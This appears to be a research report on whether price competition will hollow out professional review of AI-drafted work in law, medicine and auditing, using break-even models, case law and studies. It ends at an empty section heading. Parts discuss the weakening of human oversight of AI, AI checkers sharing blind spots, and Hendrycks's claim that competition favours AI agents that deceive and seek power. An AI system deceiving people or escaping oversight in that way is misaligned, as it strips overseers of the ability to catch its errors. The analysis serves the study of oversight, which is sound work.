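# Will Competitive Pressure Remove Human Review from AI-Assisted Work in Law, Medicine and Accounting?

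## What human review consists of and when it pays

In human review, a qualified person examines a piece of work before it takes effect and can change or stop it. Law, medicine and accounting all depend on it. A senior lawyer reads a junior's brief before filing it, a physician confirms a diagnosis before starting treatment, and an audit partner goes through the team's findings before the firm gives its opinion on a company's accounts. AI now does a growing part of the underlying work, such as drafting contracts and court papers, reading scans, writing up consultations and testing ledgers, but a licensed person is still supposed to check the result.

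Human review is expensive because it takes highly paid professionals' time, and clients rarely see it. A firm that skips it can charge less or keep the savings. Price competition might therefore gradually eliminate review as AI output gets cheaper and better, but lawsuits, licensing boards and insurers might preserve it. The outcome depends partly on what counts as review, since a firm can drop some of it and keep the rest.

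### The parts of a review

A person who reviews a brief or a scan examines the work itself, with enough of the evidence behind it to form a view. Reviewers need the skill and time to judge the work and the power to send it back, and they take responsibility for it, usually by signing. In a small practice, one person does all of this in one sitting, and there is little reason to distinguish the parts. AI makes the distinction matter because it can produce work far faster than anyone can read it, while signing still takes only a few seconds.

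*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person overseeing an AI system to reduce risk. The person must have causal power over the system or its effects, which a stop button that does nothing would not provide. They must also know about the risk and what would avert it, have self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive through a dull task, and intend to avert the risk.

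Some argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. Professional responsibility can require much less, because licensed professionals take responsibility for work by signing off on it, even if they haven't examined it. Sign-off is also the part of a review that takes the least effort and is easiest for an outsider to see, so work can appear to have been reviewed when nobody has examined it.

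### The ordinary check in law, medicine and auditing

In American law firms, a lawyer's duty to supervise assistants comes from Rule 5.3 of the professional conduct rules, which each state adopts in its own version. The Massachusetts text, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3*, requires a lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the person's conduct fits the lawyer's own obligations. According to a comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer is responsible for assistants' work product, and assistants lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. Software is not subject to professional discipline either. A comment published by the North Dakota Courts lists initial instruction, monitoring during the work and review of the project as parts of proper supervision. English solicitors also remain accountable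 for work they do through others, and *Effective supervision guidance*, from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), adds that their supervision arrangements must be effective. "Reasonable efforts" is a flexible standard, so a partner may read an appeal brief line by line but barely glance at a routine letter.

In medicine, the usual check is the treating physician's own decision. The physician weighs a laboratory value, a specialist's report or a software alert against the patient's history before deciding whether to order treatment. The physician also signs the record, including notes that other people or software drafted. Some fields add a second reader. In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a conference settles disagreements. Double reading is a stronger check than a countersignature, at least when the second radiologist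 doesn't see the first one's answer.

Auditing has the most formal arrangement. The engagement partner leads the audit team, is responsible for the audit opinion, and reviews the team's working papers, concentrating on the judgments that could change that opinion. For audits of listed companies and some other audits, professional standards also require an engagement quality review, in which a qualified reviewer outside the team examines the significant judgments before the firm issues its report. The outside reviewer does not redo the audit, and neither reviewer looks at every invoice. Law has no general rule that someone who did not do the work must review the important parts before it leaves the firm.

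### Full, sampled, exception and nominal review

In full review a person examines every output. The alternatives are ways of spending less.

In sampled review, a person examines only a chosen share of the outputs to estimate and control the error rate. Lawyers did this long before AI. *Watching brief*, a column from the Legal Action Group in England, describes a 2017 quality standard under which accredited criminal legal aid practices review at least two files per person per month, or one for supervisors. A firm can use such a sample to notice that someone's work is getting worse, but the sample doesn't protect a client whose file nobody reviewed.

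Exception review means that a person examines only the outputs that a system flags as doubtful. Its value depends on how well the flags identify errors, which Ahuja (2026) measured in *The Checking Problem* on six document tasks from regulated financial services. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the reviewer had no basis for skipping any of them, so the share needing review was 100%. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. The benefit varied widely, and in summaries of long real filings, the stated confidence was almost useless for identifying which claims were wrong. Much legal and medical work resembles summarizing a long file more than copying fields from a form.

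Some kinds of error never raise a flag, and only a person looking at unflagged cases will find them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checking in the US food assistance program. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, compared with 27 when reviewers also did ordinary review of other cases.

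An AI system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person examining that case. Sampled and exception review are therefore partly autonomous, since no one examines the cases that are not sampled or flagged. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same reasoning to automated decisions with significant effects on individuals. Under the draft guidance in its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a trained person must assess each decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Ad hoc spot-checks do not count, because the unchecked decisions had no meaningful human involvement. Contracts and audit opinions mostly fall outside that law, but the same test is easy to apply to them.

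Nominal review is sign-off without real examination. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a similar problem they call "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They propose detecting it with measures such as the average review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override the system. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. Without such measures, nominal review is very hard to distinguish from real review, because both produce the same signature and the same line on the invoice.

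### Why clients cannot police the check

Professional services are mostly credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Customers who dislike a restaurant stop going, but clients often cannot tell that they received poor professional work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the category to the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. A defective contract clause can go untested for years, and a patient may never learn that last year's scan already showed the tumor.

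Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish several ways an expert can exploit this. In undertreatment, the customer needs an elaborate service but gets a simple one. In overtreatment, the customer pays for more than the problem required. In overcharging, the expert bills for a service they did not provide. Skipping a review that the client's case needed is undertreatment. Billing a nominal review as a real one is both undertreatment and overcharging.

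*The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) reported a large laboratory experiment on what restrains experts in such a market. Sellers who knew what each buyer needed traded with buyers who did not. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) summarizes the results. Liability, which required sellers to provide a service good enough for the buyer's problem, made the market work much better. Verifiability, which allowed sellers to charge only for what they had provided, made little difference. Letting buyers choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not protect buyers from undertreatment, which rose from 53% to 73% where neither rule was in force.

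Laboratory experiments may not predict how law firms behave, and the field evidence on competition is mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of German car repair shops that found less fraud where competition was stronger, but they judge the overall effect of competition on fraud "at best ambiguous." The result on liability is firmer and suggests that what an expert stands to lose matters more than what the client can see on the bill. However, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that real markets enforce liability imperfectly. Liability is especially hard to enforce in medicine, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, because some diseases have no adequate treatment and chance affects the outcome of others, so a bad result does not prove bad service.

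### The break-even formula

Three quantities decide whether reviewing an output pays the firm that does it. Let *p* be the error rate, the chance that an output contains an error that matters. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches an error that is there. Let *L* be the loss that the firm itself bears when an error gets out. Reviewing one output then saves the firm *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and review pays when

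*p* × *d* × *L* > the cost of the review.

In an invented example, an AI system drafts documents for a firm, and reviewing each one costs $200. The reviewer catches 60% of errors. An uncaught error does $50,000 of harm, but only one in five is traced to the firm, so *L* is $10,000. The firm breaks even when *p* equals $200 ÷ (0.6 × $10,000), or about 3.3%. Below that error rate, review costs the firm more than it saves. Clients and third parties bear the rest of the harm, and counting all $50,000 lowers the break-even rate to $200 ÷ (0.6 × $50,000), or about 0.67%.

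When the error rate is between 0.67% and 3.3%, review is worthwhile for society but loses money for the firm. Suppose the error rate is 2% and the firm produces a thousand documents, so twenty contain errors. Full review costs $200,000, catches twelve of them and prevents $600,000 of harm, of which only $120,000 would have fallen on the firm. If the firm drops review, it gains $80,000, but society as a whole, including the firm, is $400,000 worse off. An AI system that improves from 5% errors to 2% therefore gives the firm a reason to stop reviewing while review still prevents three times as much harm as it costs.

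| Invented case (review costs $200, an uncaught error does $50,000 of harm) | Firm stops reviewing below | Review stops being worth its cost to society below |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 60%, firm bears one-fifth of the harm | 3.3% | 0.67% |
| Reviewer catches 60%, firm bears all the harm | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Reviewer catches 10%, firm bears one-fifth of the harm | 20% | 4% |
| Reviewer catches 10%, firm bears all the harm | 4% | 4% |

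If the firm bears all the harm, it stops reviewing when the error rate falls below 0.67%, which is also where society would want it to stop. If instead *d* falls to 10%, the firm stops reviewing below a 20% error rate, and review is not worth its cost even to society below 4%. At a 2% error rate, each $200 review would prevent only $100 of harm. Heavier liability would help in that case only by giving the firm a reason to make the reviewer better at catching errors.

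### What moves the numbers

All three quantities are less certain than the example suggests. The error rate, *p*, depends heavily on the review standard. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft for the medical record. The share of notes flagged as defective ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. *p* should count only errors that could cause the harm in *L*, and a vendor's published rate may count something else. *p* is also a rate per item, so total harm can grow even as *p* falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose harmful approvals rise by half because applications triple while better screening halves its error rate.

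The catch rate also depends on the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own examination would show it to be wrong, has the same effect. In the invented example, review at a 1% error rate costs $200 and prevents $300 of harm if the reviewer still catches 60% of errors. If long runs of clean drafts have lowered the catch rate to 10%, review prevents only $50 of harm. Review can therefore stop being worth its cost because the reviewer notices fewer errors, even at an error rate where an alert reviewer would still justify the expense.

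Reviewers also choose how thoroughly to check, which the simple formula ignores. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which more time gives a better chance of finding the defect, with diminishing returns. If an existing defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with once it has escaped, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85%. At higher error rates, a reviewer in the model who knows the true rate checks less as the AI improves, so defects still get through in about 0.85% of the work. Clients therefore get faster work but no fewer errors until the AI's error rate falls below that threshold.

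Misplaced trust in the AI makes this worse, and an ordinary time sheet doesn't show the loss. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it is can save about 12 minutes of recorded time per task but lose 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo assumes that reviewers count downstream losses as their own, but this report questions whether they do.

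Within a firm, an associate or a staff radiologist also has their own loss from failure, *L*, which may be smaller than the employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend on checking, while the institution bears a different loss from failure. The worker's best choice tends to be all or nothing. A small difference in checking skill can move a worker from doing the task by hand, or from delegating it with checks, to delegating it with none, even if the worker is neither lazy nor biased. If the model is right, a firm that wants review may lose it abruptly, and its partners may find out late.

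Cheaper forms of review can also lower the firm's threshold. Suppose the firm in the invented example reviews only the half of its documents that the system flags. If the flags are no better than chance, review costs half as much and catches half as many errors, so the threshold stays at 3.3%. If the flagged half contains 90% of the errors, the threshold falls to about 1.9%. The firm would then gain from having a person review the flagged documents at error rates between about 1.9% and 3.3%, where full review would lose money.

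A quick glance that costs $10 and catches 5% of errors would break even at a 2% error rate, because it would save the firm an average of $10 per document. The $200 review would lose the firm $80 per document at the same error rate. Where a rule requires a signature but nobody checks the review behind it, the firm therefore does better financially with the glance.

A firm could also stop checking because it has measured the error rate and found it low enough. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold, the firm has to audit roughly three divided by that threshold in drafts and find no errors in any of them. In the invented example, this means about 90 drafts for the firm's own threshold of 3.3% and about 450 for society's 0.67%. The auditor also has to catch nearly every error, so a reviewer with a 60% catch rate is not reliable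 enough.

### The three outcomes

The forecast for each kind of work is one of three outcomes. Review is kept if a qualified person still examines outputs and has the power to stop them. That person may examine every output or only a share, chosen by a sampling plan or by flags that the firm has tested. Review becomes nominal if licensed people keep signing but no longer really examine the outputs. Review is removed if the AI is openly autonomous and its outputs take effect without a person signing off on the individual case.

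The outcomes can differ between professions, and between tasks in the same office. Removal is not always the worst outcome. If the measured error rate were below 0.67%, the invented firm would be right to stop checking, and its clients would be better off with the $200. Removal is also visible, because somebody has to permit or announce it, whereas a firm can slide from real review to nominal review without changing any of its forms.

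## The view that competition will strip review out

The most pessimistic forecast is that price competition will end real review even at firms that would prefer to keep it. AI makes drafting cheap, so checking becomes most of the cost of the work. Clients compare prices and delivery times but can't see how much checking a firm does. When one firm checks less and charges less, its competitors lose clients until they do the same. Firms also need fewer juniors to write first drafts, so fewer people learn the work well enough to review it later.

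### Checking becomes most of the cost

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, estimates how much time experts save when a model tries the task first. The expert reviews the model's answer, asks for another if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if none is good enough. In Lijo's restatement of the figures, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft and the expert takes 109 minutes to review it. Even if every draft were perfect, experts would work only about 3.6 times faster. With the time spent redoing failed drafts included, they worked between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster with GPT-5. Better models can bring firms closer to the 3.6 limit, but firms would have to shorten review to go much beyond it.

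The table below applies these times to a hypothetical firm that charges $240 an hour for expert time. In this example, a human draft gets the same 109-minute review, and the table leaves out overheads and the small cost of running the model.

| | Human draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | 404 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Review as a share of total time | 21% | 96% |
| Price with full review | $2,052 | $436 |
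| Price with a ten-minute glance | $1,656 | $40 |
| Discount for skipping real review | 19% | 91% |

Skipping real review saves $396 in both columns, so AI hasn't raised a firm's gain per document. It has raised the percentage discount the firm can offer, and a client who wouldn't change lawyers to save 19% might do so to save 91%. AI also lets a firm sell more documents. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who spends 109 minutes on each document can finish about four, while one who glances at each for ten minutes can finish 48, and AI can easily draft enough for either.

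Review may also get more expensive as AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant. Suppose a firm pays a reviewer only when the output proves correct, and careful checking takes effort the reviewer values at $50. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a careless reviewer still gets paid 95% of the time, so the fee must reach $1,000 before careful checking is worth the effort. If 1% are wrong, the fee must reach $5,000. A firm can reduce this cost by planting known errors, which make carelessness easier to detect, but Bastani and Cachon conclude that some organizations will rationally rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures.

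### How one firm's discount spreads

The savings from AI show up immediately, while the errors may take years to surface. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects professional firms, from the perspective of lawyers who deal with liability claims. People close to the work feel the pressure to deliver before they see the consequences of their mistakes. Clients soon treat the faster delivery as the minimum, so a firm that returns to slower, more careful work seems to have got worse. McNerlin and colleagues expect some businesses to come to see human checking as an obstacle.

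Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the same argument about the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand control to AI, and possibly to become uncompetitive. Their larger concern is that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state once these no longer depend on human work. Professional review is a small part of that, and a law firm could lose its reviewers without this wider loss of influence.

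Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made an evolutionary version of this argument in 2023. In his scenario, people check AI output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks for efficiency. Companies that keep checking lose to those that have stopped. Hendrycks also makes the much stronger claim that competition will favor AI agents that deceive people and seek power. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions his use of verbal arguments instead of a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics both have many models he could have borrowed from.

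*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, compares the market for AI to the domestication of animals, because buyers have foresight and can select for traits such as obedience. On this view, even ruthless competition need not produce selfish machines. The same reasoning supports professional review only if clients can see whether it took place, as a breeder can see whether a dog bites, and most clients can't tell whether a partner read the contract.

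A tight budget can have the same effect as a competitor. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, discuss British policing, where forces don't compete on price, but demand is rising and money is short. They argue that a reviewer can verify an AI-written analysis of a case only by working out the correct analysis independently, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Forces can therefore achieve the promised automation only to the extent that they relax oversight.

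That claim seems too strong as a general rule. In the *GDPval* figures, review took about a quarter as long as doing the task, and a lawyer can look up a cited case much faster than they could find it. Relins and Birks are more persuasive about omissions, because someone has to read a long file to notice that a summary has left out its one important page.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Review can also fail because there is too much to read. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) starts from three conditions: people remain liable for what AI produces, a person can examine only so much in a day, and economic pressure keeps increasing the output. Naito argues that once output exceeds what reviewers can examine, review becomes nominal. The institution keeps approving work at the usual rate and seems to be working well, because undetected errors don't appear in its records.

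In Naito's later paper, *Flow-by-Flow*, the condition is that the number of items multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. If that workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overrun by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers grows at the same compound rate as the work. As evidence that review time matters, Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

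*Flow-by-Flow* limits the argument to places where outsiders can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices and courts. Diagnosis by a hospital's fixed staff falls outside it because the hospital controls its caseload. Law and accounting firms mostly fall outside it too, since they can turn clients away. For them, the capacity argument depends on the competition argument, because a firm that limits its workload to what its reviewers can handle may lose business to one that doesn't.

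Software development offers a test of this view. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

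The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or much of the old review had caught little. These measures may also miss slower kinds of damage. The pressure at this company came from an executive's target, so the study shows how volume displaces review but not how rivals undercut each other. A bad audit is also harder to notice and reverse than a bad code change.

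Other software teams have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Developers in the same study reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews because of the larger volume of code.

### The economics of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the cost of checking into a model of the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it depends on people:

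cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was correct. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a defective will can go unnoticed for decades. In the model, a long delay makes verification expensive even if the reading takes an hour, because the reviewer is answerable for the result the whole time. Experience lowers the cost by making reviewers faster, but their wages can rise faster than their speed. A task that is cheap to automate but costs more to verify than the firm's budget allows falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a reason to deploy AI unchecked.

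They then ask how much a firm will spend on verification. With slightly simplified symbols, the firm chooses its budget *B* to minimize

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*(*B*)) × *N*.

*C* is the cost of verification, and *N* is the amount of AI work. *s* is the share of that work the firm can verify on its budget, and *τ* is how closely the AI's work matches what people intended, where 1 is a perfect match. *ℓ* is the firm's loss when unverified work goes wrong. The calculation applies the break-even logic for a single document to all of a firm's AI work.

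As with a single document, better AI leads a firm to check less, and higher liability leads it to check more. The new result is that a larger volume of AI work also leads to more checking, because the firm has more to lose. In the simple undercutting account, by contrast, growth always reduces review. But the new result holds only if *ℓ* is well above zero. If firms pay almost nothing for their errors and others bear the loss, verification falls to the lowest feasible level and competitors flood the market with unchecked work. The model predicts the end of review only in this case.

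Catalini and colleagues don't estimate these quantities for any profession, and the role they give to feedback delay is debatable. A lawyer can check immediately whether a cited case exists, without waiting for a judge to do so. The delay matters more for judgments such as whether a company's allowance for loan losses is adequate, because the answer depends on future events.

### Fewer people who can review

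The same model has a "Missing Junior Loop", in which expertise grows from education multiplied by practice and fades without renewal. Education therefore adds nothing if practice falls to zero. Firms that automate junior work save money now but train fewer of the people who would later check the AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of expertise can start before the automation does, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

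Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mostly where AI mainly replaced tasks, and it held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted people. McNerlin and colleagues report predictions that headcount in professional services will fall by 30% to 50% over ten years, mostly at lower levels.

A lawyer who qualified in 2020 can review documents for another thirty years, so a lack of juniors can't explain a collapse of review by 2028. But it could make a collapse hard to reverse, because by the time clients were willing to pay for review again after a scandal, too few people might be able to do it. Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice, which could replace some of the lost training if firms or universities pay for it.

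### Whether price competition reaches specialized work

Price competition is strongest for work that clients regard as interchangeable, such as standard contracts and simple tax returns. A company selling a division for $500 million is unlikely to choose its lawyers to save a few thousand dollars on review. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect buyers to pay a premium for a guarantee from a qualified person where failure would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis and structural engineering.

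But specialized engagements also include routine work. The lawyers on that sale may have to go through thousands of ordinary supplier contracts, and a firm that has agreed a price for the whole job keeps whatever it saves on them. Buyers can also demand a share of the savings from AI, as KPMG did when negotiating the fee for its own audit. In medicine, insured patients rarely compare prices, so the pressure is more likely to come from hospitals and insurers that buy services in bulk. Competition probably reaches specialized work one task at a time, and the final judgment is the last task it affects.

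### Whether large clients can detect missing review

Large clients have their own lawyers and accountants, who can recheck a sample of what they buy. Suppose 2% of a firm's drafts contain errors and review would catch 60% of them. In a sample of 500 documents, a firm that reviews would leave four errors on average, and a firm that only signs would leave ten. If the client's checkers found every error, and it complained whenever they found eight or more, it would wrongly accuse the firm that reviews about 5% of the time and miss the firm that only signs about 22% of the time. This test requires hundreds of similar documents, so a bank that buys thousands could run it, but a family business with one lease couldn't.

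Big clients can also ask outside firms for review times, edit histories and results from tests with planted errors. This takes less work than rechecking everything, but firms can learn to produce good-looking records. If the client does recheck everything, the outside firm has even less reason to review the work itself, so review moves to the client rather than disappearing.

A client's ability to detect inadequate review is not enough if the client doesn't care. A company pays for its audit, but investors and lenders rely on it, and management may be happy with a cheap audit that finds nothing. Large clients are therefore a better safeguard when they would bear the loss themselves.

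### Whether AI checking can replace human checking

The competition argument depends on the assumption that cutting human review lowers quality. If a second AI system catches as many errors as a human reviewer for a few cents, a firm can drop human review and cut its costs without lowering quality. Catalini and colleagues call trust in such a system false confidence, because a checker trained on similar data may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that a liable person would still have to verify the checker. Both concerns are reasonable, but Catalini and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a large penalty for shared errors.

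How well an AI checker works depends partly on how many blind spots it shares with the drafter. If 2% of drafts contain an error and the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of drafts go out wrong. If shared blind spots make it miss 60%, 1.2% do. A person who misses 40% lets 0.8% through, so a checker with some shared blind spots could still beat an ordinary human reviewer. A firm would have to test the checker on the drafter's real errors to find out whether it does.

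Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The task had definite answers in a known document, so the good result is a weak guide to legal or clinical judgment. The bad result is relevant more widely, because a firm under price pressure can make AI review superficial too, just by changing an instruction.

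AI review also hasn't clearly eased the workload of the remaining human reviewers. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who had adopted it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews.

### What this view predicts

If competition is the main cause of reduced review, review should shrink first where prices are falling and clients are small, even if the AI is no more accurate there than elsewhere. Firms that keep full review should lose business or end up serving only clients who will pay extra for it. Public bodies with secure budgets and firms with few competitors should keep it longer. If reviewers' inattention were the main cause, review would weaken there too.

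The view also predicts that firms will keep cutting review after they know that errors are getting through, as long as most of the harm falls on others. A firm that restored review would not keep it for long, because its rivals would undercut it again. Lasting change would require a measure that raised costs for all firms at once, such as a legal minimum or a change in liability. How firms cut review would depend on the law. Where it requires a licensed person's signature, they would keep the signature but stop reading the work, and elsewhere they would drop both.

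## The view that liability, licensing and insurers will keep review

The competition argument works only if firms escape most of the harm their errors cause. A lawyer who sends out an unchecked AI draft is as responsible for it as if they had written it. If it is wrong, the client can sue, the licensing authority can discipline the lawyer and the insurer can charge more next year. Each of these raises *L*, the firm's own loss from an error, so review is worth its cost even at lower error rates.

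### Responsibility that stays with the professional

A person with a non-delegable duty can hand the work to someone else but remains responsible for it. Eileen Garczynski, who surveys lawyers' malpractice insurers every year, applies this to AI in Snape (2026), *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, saying that the "duty of competence cannot be outsourced to an algorithm."

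Firms also have trouble recovering the loss from the tool's vendor. According to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*, clients' negligence cases don't name legal AI vendors, because the vendors' contracts pass liability to the law firm. This gives the firm more reason to check the output, though the vendor has less reason to improve it.

A licensing authority can punish carelessness that did no damage, while a client who sues for negligence has to prove a loss. Insurers also can't restore a suspended license. American lawyers generally can't ask a client to waive malpractice claims in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer, so a firm can't just sell unreviewed contracts at the client's own risk. But disciplinary cases often start with a complaint, and clients who don't know that nobody read their contract won't complain about it.

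### Slow adoption where errors are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that firms won't rush to hand over important work to AI. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One of the more complex systems, which predicted sepsis partly from whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

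Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They concede that companies have often competed by cutting safety, as in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, but argue that this stops once regulation makes companies bear the cost. In their modern example, self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came to lead the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. However, bad contracts are much harder to notice than car crashes.

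Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with the pessimists about review itself. They think a rule requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe method. They prefer periodic audits, which are close to sampled review, and monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong, which is close to exception review. Their essay therefore supports the expectation of continued human control, but it gives little reason to expect a lawyer to keep reading every draft.

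The prediction of slow adoption already looks doubtful for law. Snape cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such figures exaggerate adoption, since many people who use AI use it rarely. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Still, their best evidence for slow adoption comes from systems that an institution has to buy, test and install, whereas an associate can start using a chatbot immediately without telling anyone.

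*The Hype Cycle Meets Malpractice Law* (2026), an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics on the blog Truth on the Market, responds to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would wipe out half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals within one to five years. It argues that even if AI can perform these workers' tasks, institutions may keep the jobs from disappearing. That may be right about jobs and still wrong about review, since a partner can keep their job while only glancing at the 48 documents they sign each day.

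### How courts decide what was careful enough

To win a negligence case, a client generally has to show that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and caused a loss by doing so. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same position. Courts often learn this from expert witnesses, who describe what competent members of the profession do.

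This makes the standard partly circular. If most firms stop reading routine AI drafts, a firm sued by a client can call witnesses who truthfully testify that hardly anyone reads them. The profession would then have lowered its own standard, and *L* would fall as review disappeared.

American courts can hold a business liable for omitting a precaution even when its whole trade omits it. The well-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning. Tug owners did not customarily supply radios, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote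 that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices, and that with some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

A less famous part of the opinion deals with something close to nominal review. The barges' owner had inspected them before the voyage, but the court called the inspection of the pumps "perfunctory," found that a sufficient one would have prevented the loss, and held the owner liable too. A firm that can prove only that a partner signed the draft could face the same problem if the client's lawyers can find out how long the partner spent on it.

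Hand's general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) requires a precaution when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times its size. This is nearly the break-even formula, except that it counts everyone's losses. In the earlier invented example, skipping review at a 2% error rate saves the firm money but fails Hand's test, because the review prevents more harm than it costs. Skipping review passes if the AI makes few enough errors or the reviewer catches too few of them. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but the test suggests that negligence law would protect review only while review is worth its cost.

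*The T.J. Hooper* could even count against human review. The tug owner's mistake was failing to adopt a new device. If AI checkers eventually catch more errors than people do, a client could use the same reasoning against a firm that relied on an associate's review instead.

Courts give custom more weight in medicine. A doctor who did what competent doctors generally do will usually win a negligence suit, even if a jury might have preferred more caution. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent as a matter of law for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though eye doctors did not routinely test patients that young. Few courts have gone that far. If hospitals generally stopped having physicians examine scans that AI had cleared, a patient harmed by a missed tumor would probably have trouble proving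 negligence.

Lawyers and accountants get some of the same deference, because juries need experts to explain what competent legal or accounting work looks like. Auditors have less freedom to lower their own standard by habit, since written standards require partners to supervise and review the work. But even a written rule may require too little. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, criticizes laws such as the EU's AI Act for requiring a person to oversee AI without making sure that person can do it.

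### What insurers have done so far

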